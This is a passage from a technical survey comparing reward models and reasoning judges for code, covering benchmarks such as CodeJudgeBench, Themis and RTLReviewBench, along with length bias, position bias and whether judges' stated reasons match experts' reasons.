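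Paul and colleagues do not report accuracy on the same pairs before alteration, so some of Skywork's low score could come from the difficulty of the programs. But the gap between the two models was small when they ranked unaltered solutions to problems from the same collection, so the alterations probably explain most of the difference. The study also did not test Skywork after the same amount of extra training on general data, so it cannot show that code data was necessary.

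Results on RM-Bench are similar, on a smaller scale. Zhu and colleagues report that code training raised the 8B model's average code score from 73.6% to 76.9%, and its score on hard pairs across all subjects from 67.0% to 71.8%. Its chat and mathematics scores also rose, and its safety score did not change. However, training on one subject can lower scores on another. When Su and colleagues trained a generative judge on code after mathematics, its RewardBench score on mathematics fell from 96.4% to 94.0%.

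CodeScaler still has a length bias. Zhu and colleagues compared the highest-scored programs from groups of attempts at the same problem, and found that those that failed their tests were 28% longer than those that passed. Correct programs that received the lowest score in their group tended to be short.

In one example, the task is to count the swaps of neighboring balls needed to move all the black balls in a row of black and white balls to the right. The correct program scans the row from left to right and, for each white ball, adds the number of black balls already passed. The wrong program scans from right to left, so it counts the swaps needed to move the black balls to the left. For a black ball followed by two white ones, the correct answer is 2, but the wrong program returns 0. CodeScaler scored the wrong program 7.5 and the correct one 4.0. The wrong program was more than twice as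 long and had a comment on nearly every step.

### Better programs from the same accuracy

The two reward models also differ when used to train a policy. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 24,000 contest problems with different sources of reward, then measured what share of its programs were correct on four benchmarks.

| Source of reward | Correct programs (%) |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.0 |
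| Skywork-V2-8B | 29.3 |
| Skywork-V2-8B with code checks | 32.0 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 33.2 |
| Running the tests | 37.0 |
| CodeScaler-8B with code checks | 38.6 |

The code checks give a reward of zero to answers that do not contain a single block of valid code. These checks account for nearly 3 of the 9 points between Skywork and CodeScaler, and the extra code training accounts for the other 6 or 7. Two reward models that score within 0.2 points of each other on ordinary correctness pairs produced clearly different policies. Accuracy on the altered pairs predicts the order of the policies better, since AceCodeRM-7B, at 62.8%, also falls between the other two on those pairs. With only three reward models, that could be a coincidence.

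CodeScaler had an advantage in this experiment because its training pairs came from the same problems. Zhu and colleagues then added 20,000 new problems without tests. The policy trained with CodeScaler reached 39.6%. Training with Skywork collapsed, and the best policy saved before the collapse had reached 31.0%.

### Ranking forty programs

A reward model used for selection has to rank many programs written by language models, not just two. Paul and colleagues collected 40 solutions per contest problem in each of C++, Java and Python and ran them against tests. They measured how well each reward model placed fully correct programs in its top ten (Hits@10) and how closely its whole ranking matched the test results (rank correlation). A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect order, and 0 means no relation. The last three columns are averages over the three languages.

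| Reward model | Ordinary correctness pairs | Altered pairs | Hits@10 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis-RM-32B | 94.3 | 82.2 | 97.9 | 0.51 |
| Themis-RM-8B | 91.8 | 73.4 | 95.4 | 0.44 |
| CodeScaler-8B | 87.4 | 73.5 | 95.3 | 0.44 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 87.3 | 57.1 | 91.1 | 0.38 |
| Nemotron-70B | 88.8 | 60.5 | 74.5 | 0.27 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7 | 53.4 | 27.3 | 0.02 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 82.5 | 62.8 | 33.9 | −0.01 |
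| AceCodeRM-32B | 73.7 | 64.2 | 21.1 | 0.14 |

Athene-RM-70B, a general model, has one of the highest pairwise scores, but its ranking of the 40 programs was close to random. Ten programs drawn at random from the 40 would include any particular correct one 25% of the time. A high score on pairs of human-written programs evidently does not guarantee a useful ranking of machine-written ones.

Themis-RM-8B and CodeScaler-8B score about the same on both of the harder tests. Themis-RM-8B was trained on almost seven times as many code pairs, but the extra data gave it no visible advantage on contest problems. The larger Themis models do better, which suggests that model size matters here.

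### AceCodeRM and the value of a code label

AceCodeRM-32B, a code reward model with 32 billion parameters, scored 73.7% on the correctness pairs, lower than every Skywork-V2 model, including the one with 0.6 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter version of AceCodeRM scored higher, at 82.5%. On the commit pairs, AceCodeRM-32B rated the faulty version above the repaired one more often than the reverse, and its score of 43.2% is too far below 50% to be chance.

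AceCodeRM's training data may be part of the explanation. According to *ACECODER* (2025), a language model wrote the tests, which were often wrong, so a stronger model wrote reference solutions to filter them. The filter improved best-of-16 results by only about one point on average. The labels were also looser than CodeScaler's. Zhu and colleagues explain that a program could count as correct if it passed more than 80% of its tests, so some of the preferred programs still had bugs.

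Loose labels are unlikely to account for the whole gap. Zhu and colleagues trained a looser version of CodeScaler that accepted programs passing more than 70% of tests. The policy trained with the looser version wrote correct programs 37.9% of the time, compared with 38.6% for the policy trained with the strict version, and did better on two of the four benchmarks.

There is also reason to doubt how well the Themis evaluation represents AceCodeRM. The same researchers report about 23% for both AceCodeRM models on the first RewardBench, far below guessing, although the models' scores on other general benchmarks are unremarkable. Other teams' results are better:

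- On a ranking test based on short Python tasks, *Scoring Verifiers* (2025) found AceCodeRM-32B to be the best reward model.
- On RM-Bench's code part, Zhu and colleagues measured 72.1% for AceCodeRM-32B, just below Skywork-V2-8B's 73.6%.
- The same team used AceCodeRM-7B to pick one of eight programs written by DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. It picked a correct program for 23.9% of problems, compared with 21.8% for Skywork-V2-8B and 18.4% without selection.

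The last result is hard to reconcile with Hits@10 scores of 34% for AceCodeRM-7B and 91% for Skywork. A mismatch in how the models received their input could cause this discrepancy, though nothing published confirms it. It is safer to conclude that AceCodeRM-32B performs about as well as a general model a quarter of its size, rather than far worse. Even so, training on code gave it no clear advantage in judging code.

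One of the tested models appears, from its name, to be InternLM2-7B-Reward with further training on 100,000 code pairs. It scored 79.8% on correctness, compared with 79.3% for the original.

### Speed, memory, readability and security

Existing reward models are much weaker on the four other qualities than on correctness. The table includes Athene-RM-70B because it was the best existing model on all four.

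| Quality | Pairs | Athene-RM-70B | Skywork-V2-8B | CodeScaler-8B | AceCodeRM-32B | Themis-RM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1,309 | 67.1 | 64.6 | 61.3 | 57.9 | 85.0 |
| Memory use | 289 | 77.2 | 71.6 | 72.3 | 40.5 | 95.2 |
| Readability | 1,499 | 75.5 | 75.1 | 73.4 | 46.4 | 87.6 |
| Security | 991 | 78.3 | 75.0 | 73.3 | 49.5 | 94.6 |

CodeScaler was trained only on correctness labels, and it is slightly worse than Skywork at judging code for speed, readability and security. A vulnerable program can pass every test, so CodeScaler would not have learned from those labels to give it a lower score.

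A reward model can score low on these pairs even when it detects the flaw. If the task description does not mention speed, the model has no particular basis for scoring the faster of two correct programs higher. Themis-RM has an advantage here because its prompt can specify which quality to judge.

### How Themis-RM learned

The Themis models are scalar reward models built on Qwen3 language models. The first stage of training used about 110,000 mostly general preference pairs, covering qualities such as helpfulness and relevance. The second used 354,010 code pairs, according to Paul and colleagues' project page. The largest group is 126,586 GitHub commits. Others include about 38,000 security fixes and about 55,000 programs into which a language model had inserted bugs.

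The prompt named one quality, such as functional correctness or security, in 65% of the training examples. It listed all the qualities in another 20% and gave no criteria in the remaining 15%. The same pair of programs can therefore get different scores depending on the criteria in the prompt, which matters when, for example, the faster program is harder to read.

The loss adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss:

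`loss = −log σ(r_better − r_worse) − λ · log p(y_better) + μ · (r_better + r_worse)²`

In the middle term, p(y_better) is the probability that the model would write the better answer itself. This term keeps training the model to write code while it learns to score it. The last term penalizes pairs of scores whose average is far from zero, since the Bradley-Terry loss ignores that average. The penalty is smaller for scores of 0.5 and −0.5, which sum to 0, than for scores of 9 and 8, which sum to 17.

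Paul and colleagues trained variants of Themis-RM-8B to see which parts of the recipe mattered.

| Variant | Correctness | All five qualities |
|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 91.8 | 89.8 |
| Prompt listing every quality at test time | 90.9 | 88.2 |
| No criteria in the prompts | 90.6 | 87.9 |
| No additional loss terms | 89.4 | 87.2 |
| No additional loss terms and no first stage | 86.4 | 85.1 |
| Correctness pairs only | 90.3 | 78.6 |
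| Five single-quality models merged | 83.6 | 77.1 |

The correctness pairs contribute most to finding bugs. A model trained on them alone scored 90.3%, and adding the data on speed, memory, readability and security raised the score by 1.5 points. The criteria prompts contributed about one point. The first stage of general training contributed three points, so a good code judge appears to benefit from general preference data too.

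A reward model trained only on correctness did poorly on some other qualities, scoring 58.8% on speed and 62.3% on readability. One trained only on security scored 78.7% on correctness.

Merging was the least successful way to cover all five qualities. The researchers trained one model per quality and then combined the models' weights, but the merged model did worse on correctness than a model trained on correctness alone. They suspect that some models' scores spread over a much wider range than others' and that the weak penalty on large scores was not enough to align them. A stronger penalty lowered accuracy.

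The programming languages in the training data also matter. Trained on 50,000 pairs in Python only, Themis-RM-8B scored 86% on Python, 83% on JavaScript and about 70% on C++. When the same number of pairs was spread over all eight languages, its C++ score rose to 84%, while its Python score fell only to 85%.

### Does the benchmark favor its makers?

Paul and colleagues built both the benchmark and the winning model, using data from the same commit pipeline. To keep the training and benchmark data separate, they drew the two sets from different projects and periods, with training commits from before March 2019 and benchmark commits from June 2019 to January 2021. They also removed training examples whose prompts shared a run of 13 words or word fragments with a benchmark prompt.

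These precautions make it unlikely that Themis-RM learned the benchmark's commits, or the conventions of particular projects, during its reward training. Its base model's earlier training on public code may have included the repaired files. But Themis-RM-8B, Skywork-V2-8B and CodeScaler-8B are all built on Qwen3, so this exposure would not explain why Themis-RM-8B beats the other two.

The training and benchmark commits are separated by date and project, but both were selected using the same kind of search terms, classifiers and language-model ratings, and a language model wrote the task descriptions for both from the same instructions. Themis-RM could therefore score well without finding the bug, by learning what this process counts as an improvement or what a later version of a file tends to look like.

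The benchmark's individual sources allow a partial check. If Themis-RM's lead came only from better judgment, it should appear on pairs from elsewhere too.

| Pairs | Link to Themis-RM's training | Themis-RM-32B | Themis-RM-8B | CodeScaler-8B | Skywork-V2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, four outside sets (1,523) | none known | 98.5 | 96.7 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Correctness, contest submissions (2,430) | trained on the same dataset's training part | 92.0 | 89.5 | 85.6 | 84.9 |
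| Correctness, commits (825) | same pipeline | 93.2 | 89.3 | 75.9 | 77.5 |
| Readability, commits (1,371) | same pipeline | 90.2 | 88.4 | 75.0 | 77.0 |
| Readability, outside set (128) | none known | 59.4 | 60.9 | 57.0 | 54.7 |
| Speed, outside set (212) | none known | 86.3 | 82.5 | 72.2 | 70.8 |
| Security, outside set (173) | trained on similar synthetic fixes | 96.0 | 94.8 | 63.0 | 65.9 |

The three 8B models are nearly tied on correctness in the outside sets. Themis-RM-8B's whole lead comes from the commits and the contest submissions, and it had trained on other examples from the same dataset as the submissions. The tie does not show that the lead is an artifact, because the outside sets are so easy for these models that a real difference might not show up.

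On readability, Themis-RM-32B scored 90.2% on commits from its own pipeline but only 59.4% on an outside set of 128 maintainability fixes. Those fixes also came from GitHub but were confirmed with CodeQL, a program that checks code against fixed rules. Guessing on 128 pairs could plausibly score up to about 59%. A general InternLM2 model with 1.8 billion parameters scored 67.2% on the same set. Much of what Themis-RM learned about readability may therefore be specific to how the pipeline chose its examples.

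The model also leads on speed and security when tested on outside data, although its training included similar synthetic security fixes. The benchmark has no large outside set of bugs from real projects to compare with. The 93.2% on commits is the best result so far on such bugs, but the Themis pipeline selected all the pairs, and no one checked them by running the code.

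## Judges that reason before they choose

To compare two programs, a reasoning judge typically solves the problem itself, traces each program on some inputs, and then names a winner.

In an invented example, two programs have to find the largest number in a list. Program A starts with `best = 0`, and program B starts with `best = xs[0]`, the first number in the list. Both then go through the list and replace `best` whenever they meet a larger number. A judge that solves the task first may work out that the starting value has to come from the list, because every number could be negative. It then traces both programs on [−4, −2]. Program A returns 0, which is not in the list, and program B returns −2, so the judge chooses B. Tracing only [3, 7, 5] would not have distinguished the programs, because both return 7.

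### Reasoning before and after the verdict

A language model writes its output in order, so its reasoning can affect its verdict only if the reasoning comes first. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) measured how much this order matters, using 114 designs in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Each design has a correct and a buggy version, with labels confirmed by simulation, and most of the bugs are real mistakes by language models. The judge saw one version at a time and decided whether it was correct.

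In the standard format, the judge gave its verdict before a short reason. For three models, Mahmud separately varied the order of verdict and reason, and whether the prompt asked for a step-by-step trace of the design. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Output format | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict first | 69.7 | 71.9 | 78.9 |
| Verdict first, then a trace | 67.1 | 68.9 | 80.7 |
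| Reason first | 77.6 | 81.6 | 85.1 |
| Trace first | 86.0 | 83.8 | 90.4 |

Writing a trace after the verdict roughly tripled the length of the answers without improving accuracy. Putting a short reason before the verdict raised accuracy by 8 points on average, and putting a trace before it raised accuracy by 13. These three models had gained the most from the combined change, so a typical model would benefit less.

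When the models gave a verdict before reasoning, they sometimes contradicted themselves. Gemma 4 called one circuit correct, then explained that it computed XOR where the specification asked for the opposite function, XNOR. Mahmud found 15 self-contradictory answers like this, and the models got all 15 right when they reasoned first.

Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms, but two of the models also missed more bugs. With a trace first, GPT-4.1 rejected 19% of the correct designs instead of 59%, but it also accepted 8.8% of the buggy ones instead of 1.8%. GPT-4.1 mini accepted 14.0% of the buggy designs, up from 2.6%. Models that already reasoned at length changed little. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, scored 97.4% in both formats.

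### The CodeJudgeBench results

CodeJudgeBench, published in July 2025, is the main comparison of reasoning judges with other judges on code. Jiang and colleagues took 1,055 programming contest problems and had strong language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempt each one several times. Tests showed which attempts were correct. Mistakes by such models tend to be subtle, so the correct and incorrect programs in a pair can be very similar.

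The benchmark covers three tasks:

- In code generation (2,103 pairs), the judge chooses between two solutions to a problem.
- In code repair (2,409 pairs), it also sees a faulty program and its error message, and chooses between two attempted fixes.
- In test writing (840 pairs), it chooses between two test cases, each consisting of an input and an expected output, one of which is wrong.

The general language models were told to write their own solution before comparing the candidates, and they could not declare a tie. The table gives the accuracy of some of the 26 judges.

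| Judge | Type | Generation | Repair | Tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | general, reasoning | 82.0 | 84.9 | 79.5 | 82.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | general, reasoning | 79.2 | 83.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 |
| QwQ-32B | general, reasoning | 76.9 | 78.2 | 74.1 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | general, reasoning | 74.9 | 75.1 | 67.3 | 72.4 |
| RM-R1-32B | trained to judge, reasoning | 65.8 | 63.9 | 58.2 | 62.6 |
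| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | general, short reasoning | 58.3 | 65.9 | 53.2 | 59.1 |
| AceCodeRM-32B | scalar, trained on code | 57.8 | 51.5 | 56.6 | 55.3 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | scalar, trained on code | 54.0 | 45.6 | 59.2 | 52.9 |

The models trained to reason at length did best, while the two code reward models were close to chance overall. On code repair, AceCodeRM-7B gave the working fix a higher score than the failed one only 45.6% of the time, which is too far below 50% to be chance.

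RM-R1-32B, which was trained specifically to judge, scored 10 points lower than Qwen3-32B, a general model of the same size. This gap does not isolate the effect of judge training because the two started from different models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the model that RM-R1-32B was built on, is a fairer comparison. It scored 67.7% without judge training, 5 points more than RM-R1-32B.

Four of the 14-billion-parameter judges also share a starting point.

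| Judge | Further training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | none | 64.7 |
| RM-R1-14B | judging pairs of answers | 63.1 |
| DeepCoder-14B | writing code | 66.0 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | solving mathematics, then coding problems | 73.9 |

Training on mathematics and code raised judging accuracy by 9 points in one case, while training to judge slightly lowered it. Jiang and colleagues suspect that RM-R1's training data contained too little code and focused on general human preferences. The trained judges also used different prompts, written by their developers, so part of the difference could come from the prompts.

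Removing comments from the code lowered the average accuracy of 12 judges on code generation from 70.3% to 69.3%. RM-R1-14B lost 3 points, while Claude 4 Sonnet gained 1. Average accuracy was 71.4% when the judges saw the full response, including any explanation around the code. Comments written to mislead a judge can do so, but those that the programming models wrote themselves seem to help slightly.

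### Why the hard pairs give such low scores

CodeJudgeBench also divides its pairs into easy, medium and hard, according to how many of the top-performing judges got each one right. Low scores on the hard pairs are therefore partly a result of how those pairs were selected.

Suppose five judges guess on every pair, and the hard set consists of the pairs that at most two judges got right. Each judge will score about 31% on that set, even though it would score 50% on new pairs. Real judges don't guess on every pair, but selecting pairs this way lowers their scores too.

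Qwen3-32B scored 97.7% on the easy code-generation pairs and 47.4% on the hard ones, while AceCodeRM-7B scored 59.5% and 50.7%. AceCodeRM's higher score on the hard pairs does not show that it is better at detecting subtle bugs. A model that mostly guesses will score about 50% on any set chosen without regard to its mistakes, and AceCodeRM's mistakes probably played no part in choosing the hard pairs because it was far from a top performer.

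The overall scores do not have this problem, because they include every pair. Mahmud's benchmark has a similar hard set, the 22 designs that at least half of the 12 judges got wrong. Mahmud recommends this set as a target for future models but warns that it gives a biased estimate for the models used to select it.

### Comparing two programs or scoring one

Jiang and colleagues found that about half of the pairs tie when judges score each program separately, but ties explain only part of why separate scoring is less accurate. If a coin toss settled every tie, QwQ-32B would be right on 69.4% of the pairs, compared with 75.5% when it saw both programs together. For Qwen3-32B, the figures are 64.1% and 74.6%. Across the five judges for which this comparison is possible, seeing both programs together raised accuracy by between 5 and 11 percentage points.

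One likely reason is that a judge with two programs can focus on where they differ, while a judge with a single program has to check every line. If the two programs differ in one loop condition, for example, the judge can search for an input on which the difference changes the result.

Side-by-side judging also helped most models in the hardware test. Mahmud measured how often a judge classified both versions of a design correctly when it saw them separately, and how often it picked the correct version in both orders when it saw them together. Gemini 3.8 Flash improved from 87% to 97% and GPT-4.1 from 40% to 62%, but gpt-oss-120b fell from 84% to 78%. The judges were allowed to reject both versions, and gpt-oss-120b did so in 29 of its 228 comparisons. Side-by-side judging is also unavailable in ordinary code review, where there is only one program.

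A difference in test format helps to explain the apparent conflict between CodeJudgeBench and the Themis evaluation of May 2026, in which scalar models beat generative ones. In CodeJudgeBench's main test, the reasoning judges saw both programs and only had to choose between them. For Themis, Paul and colleagues had every judge score one program at a time, which put reasoning judges at a disadvantage because the scores they write are coarse. R3-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning judge, ranked 52.9% of the Themis correctness pairs correctly, compared with 87.3% for the scalar model Skywork-V2-8B.

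This does not explain AceCodeRM's results, because the model scores one program at a time in both evaluations. Both versions still scored 18 to 30 points higher on the Themis pairs than on CodeJudgeBench. The difference must come mainly from the programs being judged. People wrote many of the Themis programs, while strong language models wrote both answers in each CodeJudgeBench pair.

The two AceCodeRM models are also the only scalar reward models that Jiang and colleagues tested. Reasoning judges beat both on difficult pairs, but the results don't show how Skywork-V2, CodeScaler or Themis-RM would compare with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same programs.

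### Position bias

When a judge sees both programs, their order can affect its choice. On CodeJudgeBench, swapping them changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 points, but the number of affected verdicts can be larger than this gap suggests. Let F be the share of pairs in which the judge picks the first program in both orders, and S the share in which it picks the second in both. Then:

`accuracy with the correct program first − accuracy with it second = F − S`

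A gap of 14 points means that position decided at least 14% of the pairs. If a judge picks whichever version comes first on 20% of pairs and whichever comes second on 6%, the gap is 14 points, but position decided 26% of the pairs. If both shares are 20%, the gap is zero, but position decided 40%. In the hardware test, Llama 3.3 70B changed its choice when the order changed on 20 of the 114 designs, favoring the first version in 16 cases and the second in 4.

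The direction of position bias varies by model and task. Jiang and colleagues found that RM-R1-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet favored the second answer on all three tasks. Qwen3-32B did better when the correct answer came first in code generation but second in code repair, so a correction for one task would have made the other worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate judge, had the least position bias. The newer results also suggest that stronger models are less affected. Eight of Mahmud's 12 judges changed their choice on at most one design.

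Mittal and colleagues collected developers' preferences between pairs of responses. When a pair counted as correct only if the judge chose the right response in both orders, accuracy fell by 8 to 24 points for general commercial models and by 10 to 45 points for models fine-tuned to judge. Scalar reward models lost no accuracy because they score each response separately, so the order cannot affect their scores.

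The position of the correct answer can also distort experiments on other biases. Zhao and colleagues added misleading cues to the instructions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small code model. Its overall accuracy fell when the correct answer was in one position and rose when it was in the other. Testing only the position where accuracy rose could have led researchers to conclude that the cues helped.

The problem grows when there are more than two candidates. In another part of CodeJudgeBench, each problem had five attempted solutions, and the judge passed only if it preferred a correct solution to every incorrect one. AceReason-Nemotron-14B and Qwen3-14B were almost equally accurate on ordinary code-generation pairs, at 72.9% and 72.4%, but on the five-solution test with Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs, they passed 29.9% and 37.2% of the time. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to AceReason's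 stronger position bias, since a judge that has to get several comparisons right has more chances to be misled.

### Training a judge on execution results

RM-R1's results don't show whether judge training would help if the data consisted of code with reliable labels. Venkatkrishna and colleagues tested this in *Aletheia*. They had language models write solutions to contest problems in Python, C++ and Java, and ran every program against tests. They then made lists of two to five programs, exactly one of which passed every test. The judge sees the problem and the list, writes out its reasoning, and picks a program.

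The training set contains 50,000 lists in which every wrong program failed at least half of its tests. The researchers trained judges with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. In the full recipe, the judge writes 16 answers for each list. An answer earns 1 point for the right choice, 0 for a wrong one and −1 if it breaks the required format. Training makes answers that score above average more likely and those that score below average less likely. The updated judge then writes the answers for the next step.

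The researchers removed each of the three main ingredients in turn:

- To remove long reasoning, they started from an ordinary chat model that writes only a short explanation.
- To remove negative examples, they trained only on answers that ended in the right choice.
- To remove on-policy data, meaning answers written by the current version of the judge, they trained on a fixed set collected in advance.

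The hardest evaluation uses near misses, which are wrong programs that pass 70% to 90% of their tests. The training lists were all easier. The table shows the percentage of lists where each judge picked the correct program. Guessing would be right 32.1% of the time.

| Training recipe | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 40.7 | 53.1 | 66.8 |
| Without long reasoning | 31.2 | 38.6 | 44.2 |
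| Without negative examples | 33.7 | 48.8 | 65.2 |
| Without on-policy data | 23.4 | 51.2 | 67.6 |

The smallest judge was 9 points better than guessing, and the largest chose a wrong program from a third of the lists. On lists like those in training, judges trained with the full recipe scored 49.6%, 74.8% and 88.0%. Near misses therefore lowered the largest judge's score by 21 points.

Long reasoning mattered most for the 14B judge, whose accuracy on near misses fell by almost 23 points without it. Part of that drop came from switching the starting model from a reasoning model to a chat model. The reasoning model scored 54.6% when limited to about 4,000 tokens, the same limit as the chat model. Raising its limit to 16,000 tokens added another 12 points.

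The other two ingredients, negative examples and on-policy data, made little difference to the 14B judge on near misses. Each recipe was trained only once, so gaps of one or two points could be due to chance. They mattered more on other tests. Averaged over all four of the study's tests, removing negative examples lowered accuracy by about 12 or 13 points at every size, and removing on-policy data lowered the 14B judge's accuracy by 7 points. Training without on-policy data took about a fifth of the compute per step, but the smallest judge trained this way gave a readable choice only 43% of the time, which explains how its accuracy could fall below guessing.

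Judges that reasoned longer also lost less accuracy when programs were altered to look better or worse than they are. They seem to rely less on a program's appearance when they have room to trace it. The 14B judge's accuracy fell from 73.2% on the original programs to 58.1% on the altered ones with the 4,000-token limit, but only from 88.0% to 83.7% with the 16,000-token limit.

Running a judge several times and taking the majority choice was a poor substitute for better training. A 14B judge trained without negative examples was less accurate with eight votes than the fully trained judge was with one. Voting can remove random mistakes but not mistakes the judge makes every time. Mahmud found no gain from five votes on the hardware designs because the judges gave the same verdict all five times on 93% to 94% of them.

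### Whether tuned judges keep up with newer models

A tuned judge stays fixed while the models it assesses improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using questions with known answers. They trained judges on answers from four older, weaker models, such as Gemma 2 9B, and tested them on answers from five stronger and mostly newer ones, such as Gemma 3 12B. Each pair contained a right and a wrong answer from the same model, and the judge had to pick the right one in both orders.

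Training each of three base models with three methods produced nine judges. On olympiad-style mathematics problems, all nine did worse when judging answers from the stronger models, by 0.9 to 6.2 points.

One explanation is that stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot, whatever the judge was trained on. Two results suggest that the training data also matter. Judges trained on the stronger models' answers were 0.3 to 7.6 points better at assessing those answers. Eight of these nine judges also did worse on the weaker models' answers than on the stronger models' answers, whereas difficulty alone would produce the opposite.

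Replacing an old judge with a newly trained one therefore has a clear benefit and a small drawback. On the weaker models' answers, the newer judges scored between 3.3 points below and 2.1 points above the judges trained on those answers.

These results are for mathematics, but the code judges in *Aletheia* show a similar loss. They learned from programs by models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and their accuracy fell by about 5 points on average when they judged programs by larger models from the same families. The best 14B judge fell from 88.0% to 83.7%. In both evaluations, the wrong programs failed at least half of their test cases, so the larger models' wrong programs were not simply closer to correct. Venkatkrishna and colleagues did not train judges on the larger models' programs, so it is unclear how much of the loss newer training data would recover.

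General judges are also less accurate on some models' programs than on others. Twelve judges compared on CodeJudgeBench averaged 79.5% accuracy on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's programs and 62.1% on Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Part of this gap may come from differences in problem difficulty. Jiang and colleagues kept only problems that a model solved in some attempts and failed in others, and those problems are likely to be harder when the model is a stronger programmer.

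Newer, better general models can also overtake tuned judges. The Self-Taught evaluator, a 70-billion-parameter judge built on Llama 3.1, averaged 56.4% on CodeJudgeBench. Qwen3-8B, a newer general model about a ninth of its size, averaged 65.6% with no judge training.

### Frontier models as code judges in late 2026

Two studies from November 2026 tested current models on judging single programs, which is usually harder than choosing between two. On the hardware designs, Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 97.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98.2% when it reasoned before judging.

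The other study, *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, used short Python and Java functions. Its six main judges were smaller current models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. When asked only for a verdict, they accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 10.6% of those labeled correct.

Many of those rejections were justified. Checks against the written requirements found real defects in 79 programs that had been labeled correct and had passed an earlier audit. With corrected labels, the judges rejected only 3.7% of the correct programs. This figure may be slightly too low, because the search for defects concentrated on programs the judges had rejected, so defective programs that they all accepted could still be labeled correct.

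A larger model did better on the original labels. When the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the programs labeled correct, while Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%.

These results are much better than the 82.1% that Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged on CodeJudgeBench in 2025, but the tasks are easier in some ways. The functions are short and self-contained, and the hardware designs have at most 134 lines. Most of the designs come from a public collection whose correct solutions may have been in the models' training data. Mahmud found that the models scored lower on a newer set of longer designs, and that designs with several interacting blocks had the most false rejections.

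## Whether the judge has found the bug it rules on

A judge may correctly reject a program without identifying what is wrong with it, and verdict accuracy does not measure whether the judge found the bug. Researchers have therefore compared judges' stated reasons with those of experts, checked whether judges' explanations match known bugs, and prompted judges for an input on which the program fails.

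### Comparing a judge's reasons with an expert's

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a judge gives the same reasons as human experts. It uses 1,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts chose between two answers and explained their choices. A quarter of the comparisons are about code. GPT-5 split the experts' comments into single points, dropped vague remarks and merged duplicates, which left three to seven points per comparison.

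The judge sees the same two answers, lists its five main reasons and then names a winner. Another language model compares the judge's reasons with an expert's points and scores each match from 0 to 1. If the judge calls the code illogical without locating the problem, that reason scores 0. Each reason can match only one point, so a single broad remark cannot count several times.

Let n be the number of expert points in a comparison, and S the highest total score that any one-to-one matching achieves. The measure, called rationale consistency, is the average of S/n over all N comparisons:

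`rationale consistency = (S_1/n_1 + S_2/n_2 + … + S_N/n_N) / N`

In one case, the user wanted short advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 and the message that playing a game in advance relieves stress. The experts preferred answer B and made four points:

- Answer A never names the product.
- Answer A uses hashtags, which do not suit advertisements.
- Answer A exceeds 100 characters.
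- Answer B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

Two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3, also chose B, so a test that checked only verdicts would give both full marks. But o3-mini said it chose B because B announced its ads as "Under 100 Characters", used emojis and labeled its options clearly. It had not checked the length of either answer, and it matched none of the 4 points. The larger model, o3, matched 3 of the 4 because it noticed the missing name, the excess length and the missing idea.

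Wang and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best scored about 0.4. o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3, although the two chose the experts' preferred answer about equally often. Using a different language model for the matching barely changed the scores.

The researchers then trained judges in two ways. They rewarded some only for choosing the experts' preferred answer. For others, they multiplied the reward for the verdict by a score for matching the experts' reasons, so a correct verdict with no matching reason got no reward. The table shows rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 and on a separate set of creative-writing comparisons.

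| Training | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Verdicts only | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Verdicts and reasons | 0.37 | 0.25 |

During training, both kinds of judge earned nearly the same reward for their verdicts. But the judge trained on verdicts alone went from praising the winner without comparing it with the other answer in 18% of its reasons to doing so in 62%. Rewarding reasons alone did not work either, because the judge's verdicts stopped following from them.

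The judges rewarded for their reasons were also more accurate on code. The table gives their accuracy on the code parts of RM-Bench and JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons.

| Judge | Training | RM-Bench code | JudgeBench code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | verdicts only | 77.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | verdicts and reasons | 82.2 | 90.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | verdicts only | 81.3 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | verdicts and reasons | 84.4 | 95.2 |

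The 19-point gain on JudgeBench amounts to only eight pairs, because that part has just 42. The gains of 3 to 4 points on RM-Bench are smaller but more reliable. Wang and colleagues conclude that the judges learned to verify code logic. Their results are consistent with this, but they did not test whether the judges named the bugs in these programs.

### Whether a poor match means a missed fault

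A judge can find a real fault and still score zero if the expert didn't mention it. Suppose an expert criticizes a sorting function for being slow and lacking comments, and the judge flags a crash on an empty list. If the crash is real, the judge has found the most serious fault but matched neither of the expert's points. The experts' points also include matters of taste, such as the hashtags, so a score of 0.4 does not mean that the judge missed 60% of the faults.

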